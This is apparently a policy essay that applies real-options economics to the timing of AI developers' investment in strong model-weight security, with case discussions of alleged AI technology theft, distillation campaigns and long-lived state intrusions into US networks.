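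If stopping is permanent, the firm should tolerate heavy losses before it stops, because the attacks may ease off. In the numerical example, the firm would stop when attacks cost 27 a year if it simply compared costs with income. The *β*/(*β* − 1) multiple raises this threshold to 36 if the cost fluctuates by 10% a year, and to 45 if it fluctuates by 20%.

Chronopoulos and colleagues then add a better security control that arrives at a random time. The firm can suspend the project, install the control when it arrives and start again. This option makes the firm stop sooner, because stopping no longer means giving up the project for good. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be to pause work on a model that it can't yet protect. If better protection is on its way, that is a reason to pause rather than to continue without it.

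In the model, the control arrives at the same average rate whatever the firm does. That assumption suits a software patch, which the supplier will release anyway, but not the special chips in the SL5 standard, which customers have to request early. Bernanke mentioned a related exception in 1980, which is that uncertainty can be a reason to start if investing is itself a way to learn. A developer that ran one small team under SL5 rules for six months would learn more about the cost than one that waited.

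A growing threat can also justify waiting. Tatsumi and Goto (2010), in *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, found that firms facing a rising threat should invest more but later, while firms facing a falling threat should invest less but immediately. They also found that more efficient protection makes it worth investing earlier. Waiting while a threat rises makes sense if the firm can bear the losses in the meantime and will get more from a larger purchase later.

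### One theft that nobody notices

These arguments for waiting mostly rely on the same assumptions: the defender sees the attacks, survives them, faces more of the same kind, can put up a new defence quickly, and counts only its own losses. A foreign government that copies a model's weights once, without anyone noticing, could make all of them false.

A defender can't react to a theft it doesn't know about, and it may also mistake a failure to detect theft for safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is trying to steal its weights, and that such an attempt would have a 40% chance of succeeding within a year. A year without a detected theft would lower the developer's estimate from 50% to about 38% if it noticed every theft, but only to 49% if it noticed one in ten. In the second case, the developer would be wrong to feel reassured. Barth and colleagues' defender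 would do worse still, since it spends nothing on a route until it has seen someone use it.

The losses in these models are also small enough for a defender to absorb repeatedly. In Böhme and Moore's model, each successful attack costs 2.5% of the value of a $1 million asset, or $25,000. Reacting to attacks instead of buying every defence at the start raises the share of rounds with a successful attack by 3.7 percentage points, which adds an average loss of $925 a round. If one attack destroyed the whole asset, the same increase would cost $37,000 a round, and a defender would buy more defences at the start. Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is a poor way to deal with catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to apply what it learned.

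How much this applies depends on the model. A developer can survive the theft of an ordinary model and protect the next one better. But if the stolen model can already do most of the work of AI research, the developer may never regain its lead.

Buying security and losing a model to theft are both irreversible. Arrow and Fisher dealt with a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Building on a wilderness destroys it for good, so uncertainty about its value is a reason to leave it alone for now. The same reasoning favours securing a model early, which preserves the choice of who may use it. However, early spending rules out other uses of the money, which is a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on the case, but a dangerous model could do far more harm in a thief's hands than a developer would lose by building a secure facility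 too early.

In Gordon and colleagues' example, the consultants can start work on the day the company hires them. Barth and colleagues assume the defender can move its whole budget between rounds at no cost. Both assumptions are roughly realistic for tightening access to servers, but not for shielded buildings or new chips.

Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out the costs that insecurity imposes on other people. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave those costs little or no weight. If only 200 of the 500 loss in the example fell on the developer, buying now would be worth −40 to the developer and waiting would be worth 30, so it would wait even if the loss was certain to come before the security did.

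The assumptions are much more realistic for attacks by criminals than for attacks by states. For example, the April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview became known, and a developer can tighten its contractors' access within weeks of such an incident. For threats like these, it makes sense to get basic security working and keep some of the budget for whatever attackers try next.

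## Why long construction times weaken the case for waiting

In the example where security costs 100 and has a 0.3 chance of preventing a loss of 500, buying now was worth 50 and waiting a year was worth 120. Suppose the developer still learns after a year whether the dangerous capability is coming, but the security takes longer to build than the time left before the capability would arrive. The developer would then buy nothing, because the security would either be finished too late or not be needed, so waiting is worth 0. Buying now is still worth 50, because a programme started today would finish in time.

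The price, the loss, the probability and the date of the news are the same as in the original example, but a developer that starts building after the news no longer finishes before the loss. It still learns just as much by waiting, but it can't use that information to prevent the loss.

The size of the loss also matters again. With a loss of 5,000, buying now is worth 1,400 and waiting is still worth 0. The bad news principle, under which a larger loss gives no extra reason to hurry, holds only for a developer that can react in time.

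A long construction time doesn't always favour starting now, though. Suppose the capability will arrive in three years or not at all, and the lab will find out which after one year.

| Time needed to build | Buying now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two years | 50 | 120 |
| Between two and three years | 50 | 0 |
| More than three years | −100 | 0 |

In the last row, even a programme started today would finish too late, so the developer would waste its 100 unless it also postponed the model. Published lead times for SL5 range from about two to five years, so with these dates the right choice depends on which estimate the developer believes.

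A developer may also be unsure whether it could finish in time if it started after the news. If the chance of finishing in time is *q*, waiting is worth 0.3 × (500*q* − 100), or zero if that is negative. Waiting is then better than buying now only if *q* is above 53%, or above 95% if the loss is 5,000. The same figures apply if *q* is instead the share of the loss that late security would still prevent, for example by protecting later models.

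### Building that can stop halfway

Economists have studied slow construction mostly for factories and power stations, and they disagree about whether it makes uncertainty a reason to hurry. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1985) found that uncertainty favours caution even when building is slow. In their model, a firm is considering a factory that costs $6 million. It can spend at most $1 million a year, so building takes at least six years. The value of a finished factory rises and falls at random by about 20% a year. The firm can stop building at any time and resume later at no cost, but it can't get back what it has spent.

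Spread over six years, the $6 million is worth $5.65 million in today's money. Under an ordinary calculation that allows for the income the firm misses during construction, the firm would start once a finished factory was worth about $8.1 million. Under Majd and Pindyck's calculation, it should wait until the factory would be worth $11.02 million, or $24.53 million if the value fluctuates by 40% a year instead of 20%.

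Delay costs this firm fairly little. If it starts a year late, it loses a year of income and then owns the same factory. Uncertainty doesn't raise that cost, but it makes the firm more likely to regret having started.

The threshold falls quickly once construction starts. With $3 million left to spend, the firm should continue if the finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million, less than half the value it needed to begin. With $1 million left, $1.82 million is enough. Similarly, a developer halfway through a security programme should often finish it, even if it now expects dangerous models to arrive so late that it wouldn't start the programme today.

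However, stopping and restarting would be expensive for a developer. A chip maker may give the developer's place in the production schedule to another customer, and vetted staff may leave. Majd and Pindyck acknowledge that real firms pay to maintain a half-finished site and keep its workforce, but they leave those costs out. Including them would make the firm more careful about starting. More importantly, a factory finished late still earns money, but security finished after a model is stolen can't undo the theft.

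### How uncertainty can bring investment forward

Bar-Ilan and Strange reached a different result in 1996. In their model, a fixed time passes between the investment and the first revenue, and the firm can abandon the project. These two assumptions can make uncertainty a reason to start early, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a factory costs 10 and takes six years to build. It will then make one batch of goods at a running cost of 100 and sell it at the market price. If the price is equally likely to be 90 or 110, the firm earns 10 half the time, and otherwise abandons the factory and earns nothing. The average is 5, less than the 10 it costs to build the factory, so the firm shouldn't build.

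Now suppose the price is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The average price is still 100, but the factory earns 50 half the time and nothing the other half. Its average earnings rise to 25, and starting now is worth 15.

If the firm could build overnight, it would do better to wait and build only after seeing a price of 150. Waiting would then be worth half of (50 − 10), or 20. But if construction takes six years, a firm that waits to see the high price has nothing to sell when that price comes.

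Greater uncertainty thus makes very high and very low prices more likely. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) points out that the firm can limit its losses from low prices by abandoning the project. It still keeps all the gains from high prices. A finished factory is therefore worth more on average, and a firm that hasn't started one gives up more. *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events* (Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda) notes that uncertainty still increases the benefit of avoiding a bad investment, as in the usual theory. But if construction takes long enough, the growing loss from not having a factory ready can outweigh that benefit.

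How long the delay must be for uncertainty to encourage investment depends on how much uncertainty there is. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. When the delay is short, uncertainty discourages investment, but when it is long, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it. A longer delay widens the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

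An earlier version of the paper, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, instead describes an upside-down U in the profit level that triggers investment. A higher trigger means later investment, so more uncertainty would encourage investment only when uncertainty is already high. Both versions agree about the effect of longer delays, but a developer can't use them to tell whether today's uncertainty about AI is a reason to hurry.

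Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, studied a problem closer to security. In their model, an electric utility pays one penalty for demand it can't meet and another for idle capacity, much like the costs *k* and *c* of being late and early. If a new plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the utility build later and bigger. If it takes eight years, uncertainty makes far less difference, and for realistic values the utility builds slightly earlier and smaller. In the extreme case, with a long delay and no discounting of future costs, the utility should build exactly as if demand grew steadily at its average rate.

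A developer with a long lead time may therefore gain little by waiting for forecasts to settle, since much of the uncertainty will clear up only during construction, whenever that begins. But the utility can keep adding plants, and a shortage costs it money only while the shortage lasts.

### What carries over to security

The firm in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model can abandon its project if prices are low. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is to finish preparing for SL5 but never activate it. The argument for starting early under uncertainty is therefore stronger for preparation than for working under strict rules. A developer that prepares and then finds it doesn't need SL5 loses the money it spent but avoids years of slower research.

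The argument also depends on a finished facility being worth more when the danger is greater, which is true if SL5 works against the attackers who come. But if the more pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a more valuable target may attract attacks that no facility can stop.

Construction times are also uncertain. Jeon and Nishihara cite the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3. Construction began in 2005 and was expected to end in 2009, but it took until 2022. They show that such uncertainty leads a profit-seeking firm to invest earlier because, with discounting, finishing two years early adds more to the present value of revenue than finishing two years late takes away.

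For security, the more important reason is that being late is usually worse than being early. If *L* is the uncertain lead time and *T* the date of need, a programme started at time *S* is late when *S* + *L* is after *T*. The *c*/(*c* + *k*) rule still applies, but to the latest safe start, *T* − *L*, instead of to *T* alone.

Suppose a developer will certainly need the security in four years, and building it will take two to four years, with every length equally likely. If the developer plans on the average of three years, it will start in a year and have an even chance of being late. If being a month late is four times as bad as being a month early, it should accept only a 20% chance of being late, which means starting in about five months.

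A developer will also learn more about how long SL5 takes from designing a building and negotiating with a chip maker than from another year of forecasting, so Bernanke's exception for investments that produce information applies. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of drug trials, which a company can stop if the early results are poor.

### An event whose date nobody knows

In most of these models, the firm watches a price or a value that changes gradually. A developer may instead be waiting for a single event, such as the completion of a model that can automate AI research. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda study a firm in a similar position, which must decide when to pay to launch a new product. Profits will grow until an event such as the arrival of a rival product, whose date is unknown, and shrink from then on.

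The firm most wants to avoid launching just before the decline. By waiting a little longer, it gives up some profit, but it saves interest on the launch cost and may avoid that mistake. It should launch when its yearly profit would reach

*K*(*r* + *λ*) / (1 + *λ*/(*r* + *α*))

where *K* is the launch cost, *r* the interest rate, *α* the rate at which profits grow and later shrink, and *λ* the yearly chance that the decline begins, if it hasn't already. With a launch cost of 100 and both rates at 5%, the firm should launch at a yearly profit of 6.7 if the decline has a 5% chance of beginning each year. If the chance is 20%, it should wait until profit reaches 8.3, which takes about four and a half years longer.

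This choice depends only on the chance of a decline around the planned launch date. Greater uncertainty about when the decline will come has no fixed effect, because it can make a decline just after the launch more or less likely. The firm should wait longer if that chance rises and launch sooner if it falls.

The arrival of a dangerous model makes security worth buying, and the worst time for it to arrive is just before the security is ready. Greater uncertainty about when the model will arrive is therefore a reason to start earlier if it raises the chance of an early arrival above what the developer can accept.

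One hypothetical forecast spreads the date of need evenly between four and eight years from now, and another spreads it evenly between now and 12 years from now. Both average six years, and the lead time is two years.

| Cost of a month late | Start if the need comes in 4–8 years | Start if the need comes in 0–12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Four times a month early | In about 2 years 10 months | In about 5 months |
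| Same as a month early | In 4 years | In 4 years |
| A quarter of a month early | In about 5 years 2 months | In about 7 years 7 months |

Under the wider, less certain forecast, a developer that fears being late would start more than two years earlier, while one that fears being early would start later by the same amount. Both could be right about how much harm being late or early would do them.

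Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda's result applies without this reversal to equipment that may become obsolete. The SL5 standard might change just after a developer pays for chips that meet the current version. The developer has a reason to delay the order if a revision is likely in the next few months, but much less reason if the revision is likely to come years later.

### Two losses that nobody can undo

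Most of these models treat only the spending as irreversible, but the damage it would prevent can also be irreversible, as environmental economists have long recognized. Arrow and Fisher's case for leaving a wilderness alone, for example, holds even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

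Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument for waiting to two periods. Suppose a forest will be worth 10 in the second period if a planner builds on it, and either 0 or 18, with equal probability, if the planner leaves it alone. The planner will learn which before the second period begins. The untouched forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds at once. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 18 and build if it turns out to be worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 14 on average, 4 more than building immediately. Building in the first period makes sense only if the extra income from that period is more than 4.

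Fisher shows that this 4 is mathematically the same as an investor's value of waiting. The formula favours whichever choice the decision maker can still change later, which is not spending for an investor and not building for a planner. A developer with weak security has no such choice, because it may be unable to recover either the money it spends or the weights it fails to protect.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) weighs the two irreversibilities against each other in an invented example. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does an estimated $20 of harm for every year it stays in the environment, and 2% of the pollution disappears each year. In ten years, society will learn whether the harm is $10 or $30 a ton. By an ordinary calculation, acting now would gain $0.5 billion.

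A society that acts now also gives up the chance to learn first that it doesn't need to spend the $2 billion, and this calculation leaves out that cost. Pindyck compares the expected saving from waiting with the expected harm from ten more years of emissions. If the harm proves low, emissions continue after the ten years, so he includes the expected harm from those too.

| Case | Saving from waiting ($ billion) | Harm from waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
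|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

The rate at which pollution disappears corresponds to the rate at which a stolen model becomes outdated, so the developer has less reason to wait if the thief could use the model to build successors. The last row corresponds to security investments that a developer can resell or reuse, such as a building site.

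*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) surveys the climate research of the time. In the studies that leave out catastrophes, the sunk cost of policy mostly outweighs irreversible environmental damage, because a policy commits society to a large expense, while waiting another year adds only that year's emissions. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* corrects a mistake in one of Pindyck's own models, but the mistake affects only the case where harm rises with the square of the pollution.

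The answer can reverse when pollution might trigger a catastrophe. Pindyck describes work by Tsur and Zemel in which a catastrophe occurs once pollution passes an unknown level, so the best policy is very cautious. In a model by Clarke and Reed, caution makes sense only if polluting less makes the catastrophe much less likely. If it would happen anyway, polluting more might be better for society. But these studies assume that a catastrophe can happen, and Pindyck found little evidence about how likely real ones were.

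The theft of an ordinary model, which a developer can survive, resembles a year's emissions. The sunk cost of SL5 should usually outweigh the loss of such a model's weights, especially if the model will soon be outdated or the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. The theft of a model that can automate AI research is more like the catastrophe, so the loss of the weights should outweigh the sunk cost, provided that SL5 would make the theft much less likely. If a rival state is about to build an equally capable model, security prevents less harm and the sunk cost matters more.

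A long construction time also changes which models a delay puts at risk. Suppose SL5 takes three years to build. A developer that starts in December 2026 will be ready at the end of 2029, and one that starts a year later will be ready at the end of 2030. The delay doesn't affect the safety of today's models, but it leaves the models of 2030 without SL5. Waiting became a mistake at a 14% chance of theft when the loss was 500, and at 1.4% when the loss was 5,000. A developer with a three-year lead time should compare those figures with the chance of theft it expects in 2030, when its models will probably be more capable and more attractive to steal.

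## Why states may spy on AI developers before models are dangerous

The calculations so far assume that strong security becomes necessary when a dangerous model exists. But a state that expects such models could start spying years earlier, and some of what it steals may still be useful when they arrive. The argument for guarding against this has three premises:

1. States already want what AI developers hold.
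2. Some of it will keep its value until dangerous models exist.
3. Stealing it is cheaper now than it will be once developers' defences improve.

If all three are true, developers need security in place before their models have the dangerous capability. How much earlier depends mainly on how long the stolen material stays useful.

### Four cases and the evidence of state involvement

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is unusually well documented because it went to trial. Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, and in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware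 and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

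In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge had ruled earlier in the case that the government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft (Courthouse News quotes the order). Even so, in August he threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He said the trial evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

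The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, accusing them of taking part in the theft or supporting it.

The court found that Ding stole the technology but did not find that a state directed the theft. The case is still some evidence of what the Chinese government wants, since Ding expected to profit from that demand. A state that spends heavily on AI can attract stolen technology without sending anyone to steal it. But SL3 should stop an employee who copies files without outside help, so the case is a better argument for finishing SL3 than for starting SL5.

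Much less is known about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models (The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024)). OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Their belief is the only public evidence about state involvement, which remains possible.

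The NSA, CISA and FBI have accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through intermediaries to hide their origin, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

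The agencies say this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they do not allege the government directed it.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the US of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry did not respond to the specific allegations about each company (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

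The advisory gives little public evidence for its details, and at least one looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Other evidence supports the general accusation, though. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API by 2024. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Chinese companies therefore probably distil American models on a large scale, but their government's role is much less clear.

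Distillation is also a poor argument for SL5. A distiller queries the model as a paying customer would and never accesses the weights, so sealed buildings and special chips would make no difference. The agencies instead recommend spotting suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026)). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and no state has been accused of involvement. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic considers the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, so intelligence agencies would presumably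 also want the access these hobbyists had.

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Evidence of state involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Chip and infrastructure secrets | Prosecutors alleged intent to benefit China, but the judge found too little evidence |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of model design | None public, and executives believed the hacker acted privately |
| Distillation, from 2024 | Answers from American models | US agencies allege that China's government was probably aware, and China rejects the accusations |
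| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of an unreleased model | None alleged |

The four cases show strong demand in China for American AI technology, though none proves that a state stole anything from an AI developer. That demand supports the first premise, which is only about what states want. States also have the means. In 2024 Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack US government networks.

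Before models are dangerous, states may treat AI developers as routine targets rather than top priorities. If so, early spying is a reason to reach SL4 sooner but doesn't help much in deciding when to have SL5.

### How quickly stolen assets lose value

A stolen model loses its advantage as newer models overtake it. The companies named in the advisory seem to have had this problem, since they kept returning for newer material. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, then Kimi K3 on data from the much newer Claude Fable 5. Weights that a state steals years before dangerous models exist will probably be of little use by the time those models arrive.

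An algorithmic secret can stay valuable longer, because a method that makes training cheaper may work for several generations of models. It loses its value when others discover it, someone publishes it or a better method replaces it. Source code probably ages faster because engineers keep rewriting it, although a competitor can still learn from old code how to organise a large training run. Ding's case gives no evidence about how long such material stays useful. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

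Knowledge of a company's network stays useful until the company changes its systems and habits. People gained access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic had only just announced it. They guessed where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models (Fortune (2026)). This single example doesn't show that such knowledge stays useful for years.

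A relationship with an employee may be the most durable asset. A spy who recruits an engineer in 2026 could receive the company's newest secrets in 2029, if the engineer still works there and has access to them.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose each asset loses half its remaining value over a fixed period, its half-life. After *t* years, an asset with a half-life of *h* years keeps 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its original value. The half-lives in the table are invented.

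| Asset | Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 months | 25% | 2% | Almost nothing |
| Source code | 1 year | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| Knowledge of the network | 18 months | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| Algorithmic secrets | 2 years | 71% | 35% | 13% |
| Relationship with an employee | 3 years | 79% | 50% | 25% |

If dangerous models are three years away, weights that a state steals today will be worth almost nothing when those models arrive, but an algorithmic secret stolen today will keep about a third of its value. On these figures, the second premise is false for weights and true for secrets and people.

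Although stolen weights quickly lose value, early spying can make later thefts easier. A state could use its knowledge of a company's network, a recruited employee, or hidden access to the company's computers to steal the weights of a dangerous model while they are new.

### Stealing while defences are weak

The best-known developers are still at about SL3, and SL5 is not planned before 2028, so a state has a reason to steal from them soon. Publishing a target date for strong security could encourage an attack by showing spies how long they have.

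Suppose a state has a 60% chance of stealing an asset today and only a 10% chance in three years, when dangerous models arrive and strong security is in place. If it waits, a successful theft gets it the asset's full value, so waiting is worth 10% of that value. Stealing today is worth 60% of whatever value the stolen asset still has in three years.

The state does better by stealing algorithmic secrets now, since 60% of 35% is 21%, but it does better by waiting to steal weights, since 60% of 2% is about 1%. Stealing now is better for any asset that retains more than a sixth of its value after three years, which means a half-life above about 14 months.

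States have less reason to steal early if dangerous models are further away. If those models are six years off and the other figures stay the same, an asset's half-life must be above two years and four months to justify stealing early. Of the assets in the table, only the relationship with an employee has a half-life that long.

A state could steal today's weights and come back later for better ones. The risk of getting caught might deter it, since a developer that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security and make the next one harder. A discovered theft can also bring sanctions or spoil negotiations. An intelligence service that expects a much more valuable model in 2029 may prefer to save its best methods for that model.

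Defences also may not improve as much as the example assumes. If RAND's more pessimistic experts are right that even SL5 wouldn't keep out a leading state, such a state loses little by waiting. AI may also make attacks easier while developers strengthen their defences. The third premise is therefore most convincing if strong security works, which is also the only case in which that security is worth building.

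### Cheaper ways to catch up

A state may have little need to spy if its companies can get most of what they want in other ways. Researchers publish many of their methods, and some developers release their weights. A company can distill a model for the price of a subscription, and those caught doing so have mostly faced closed accounts and public accusations. The alleged distillation by Chinese companies is weak evidence against large-scale weight theft, because they would have little need to buy access to Claude or GPT if they had copies. However, an intelligence service that had stolen the weights might not share them with companies.

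These cheaper routes may become less useful. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). More importantly, nobody can distil a model without access to its answers. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, as people at OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing, a rival will have to steal those models or build its own. Withholding a model can therefore make spying more attractive, even if the model doesn't change.

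The lack of proven state thefts is hard to interpret. The public learns of one only if the developer notices it, someone traces it to a state, and someone discloses it. If the chances of these steps were 30%, 50% and 30%, the public would hear of only 4.5% of state thefts, and even if ten had happened, there would be a 63% chance that none was public. Even a break-in that the developer notices can stay hidden. OpenAI did not report its break-in to the authorities, and the public learned of it from journalists more than a year later.

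But the lack of evidence doesn't support the argument either, because ten hidden thefts and no thefts would look much the same from outside. A developer has information the public lacks, including its own access records and whatever intelligence agencies are willing to share, and should give that more weight than the absence of news reports.

### How much earlier the need comes

Here, the *X* in Mosca's inequality is the number of years that a stolen secret stays useful. To account for early spying, the developer can work out the best readiness date as before and then subtract *X*.

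In the earlier example with a median of six years, a developer for which being late is four times as bad as being early should be ready in about 23 months. To protect weights that stay useful for six months, it should be ready in 17 months. To protect algorithmic secrets that stay useful for two years, it should have been ready a month ago.

Losing a secret early probably does less harm than leaving a dangerous model unprotected, because the thief gets an ageing method and still has to build the model. That last result treats the two harms as equal. If losing a secret early does only a quarter as much harm, being late is no worse than being early, and the best readiness date is six years away, or four after the subtraction. So even with early spying, the protection of secrets may be overdue or may have years to spare, depending on how much a stolen secret would help the thief.

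Some protections are also easier to justify early than others. Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts and tightening contractors' access take months at most and disrupt research little, so even a modest risk of early spying is reason enough to do both now. Vetting staff takes much longer to set up, but it protects against recruited employees, who stay useful to spies the longest. Early spying is therefore a stronger reason to start vetting staff than to order special chips, which mainly protect weights.

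## Intrusions that a later upgrade does not remove

SL5 would make it much harder for a spy to get into a developer's network, but it might not remove one who is already there. Many protections work by distinguishing staff from outsiders, and they would treat an attacker who has an administrator's password or a job at the company as staff.

A developer could reach SL5 before it trains its first dangerous model and still lose that model to someone who got in three years earlier. To prevent this, the developer has to find intruders before the upgrade or avoid carrying over whatever gives them access into the upgraded system.

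### What an attacker can keep

| What the attacker keeps | What could remove it | What would probably leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Access to ordinary systems, through stolen logins, changed settings or hidden programs | Replacing all logins and rebuilding the affected machines at the same time | Fixing only the flaw that first let the attacker in |
| Altered hardware or firmware | Replacing the equipment, or sometimes reinstalling firmware checked against the maker's original | Changing passwords or reinstalling the operating system |
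| Recruited or planted staff | Vetting, investigation and withdrawal of access | New buildings, chips and encryption |
| Information already copied | Nothing, though the developer can make some of it outdated | Any later protection |

Firmware is the software built into a device that runs beneath the operating system. An attacker who has altered it can keep access even if the owner wipes the device and reinstalls all the other software. Replacing the device helps only if the new one is uncompromised, so the developer also has to check the supplier.

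A spy on the staff may be the hardest intrusion for an upgrade to remove, because the people who know the models best will move into the new facility along with the models. The spy would still be inside, though SL5 rules would limit what any one person could take.

Later security upgrades cannot protect information that has already been copied, as with recorded internet traffic. The developer can only make some of it outdated, for example by replacing a network whose layout the attacker has learned.

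### Years inside American networks

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, is the closest parallel to a spy who waits for a future AI model. It breaks into American power, water, transport and communications companies. US agencies believe it wants to be able to disrupt those companies' services in a war or other crisis, so it has to keep its access until then. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, the NSA and the FBI.

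The group relied mainly on valid logins, so much of its activity looked like an administrator's ordinary work. It also returned to collect new logins, and at one organisation it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. CISA, NSA and FBI advise any victim to assume that every account is compromised, and to disconnect from the internet and reset all passwords.

Even a small target can take a long time to notice an intrusion. Volt Typhoon spent 300 days inside the network of LELWD, an American utility, which afterwards changed the network's layout to cut off any remaining access (ITPro's *300 days under the radar*). China denies any involvement in Volt Typhoon. In February 2026 Rob Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, said the group was still active and that there were compromised sites "we will never find" (The Record's *Researchers warn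 Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). Dragos sells this kind of investigation, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Several large electricity companies can already find and remove the group, and Lee was less pessimistic about them than about water utilities. A leading AI developer should be at least as capable as a large electricity company.

Telecom companies know that intruders got in but have trouble confirming that the intruders have left. Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine American carriers, and the public learned of it in late 2024. Its activity partly overlaps with a campaign that has run since at least 2021, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025).

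Large telecom carriers said they had contained or removed the Salt Typhoon hackers. In May 2025 the FBI's Brett Leatherman agreed that the hackers were largely contained, but he was still waiting for the companies to confirm that the hackers were gone (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025). The companies were checking whether the hackers had created other ways in.

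That December, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had not supplied the proof she had asked for in June (Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Mark Warner, who receives intelligence briefings, was getting conflicting assessments from different agencies and believed the hackers were still inside (Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025)). In February 2026, another FBI official called the group's threat "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026)).

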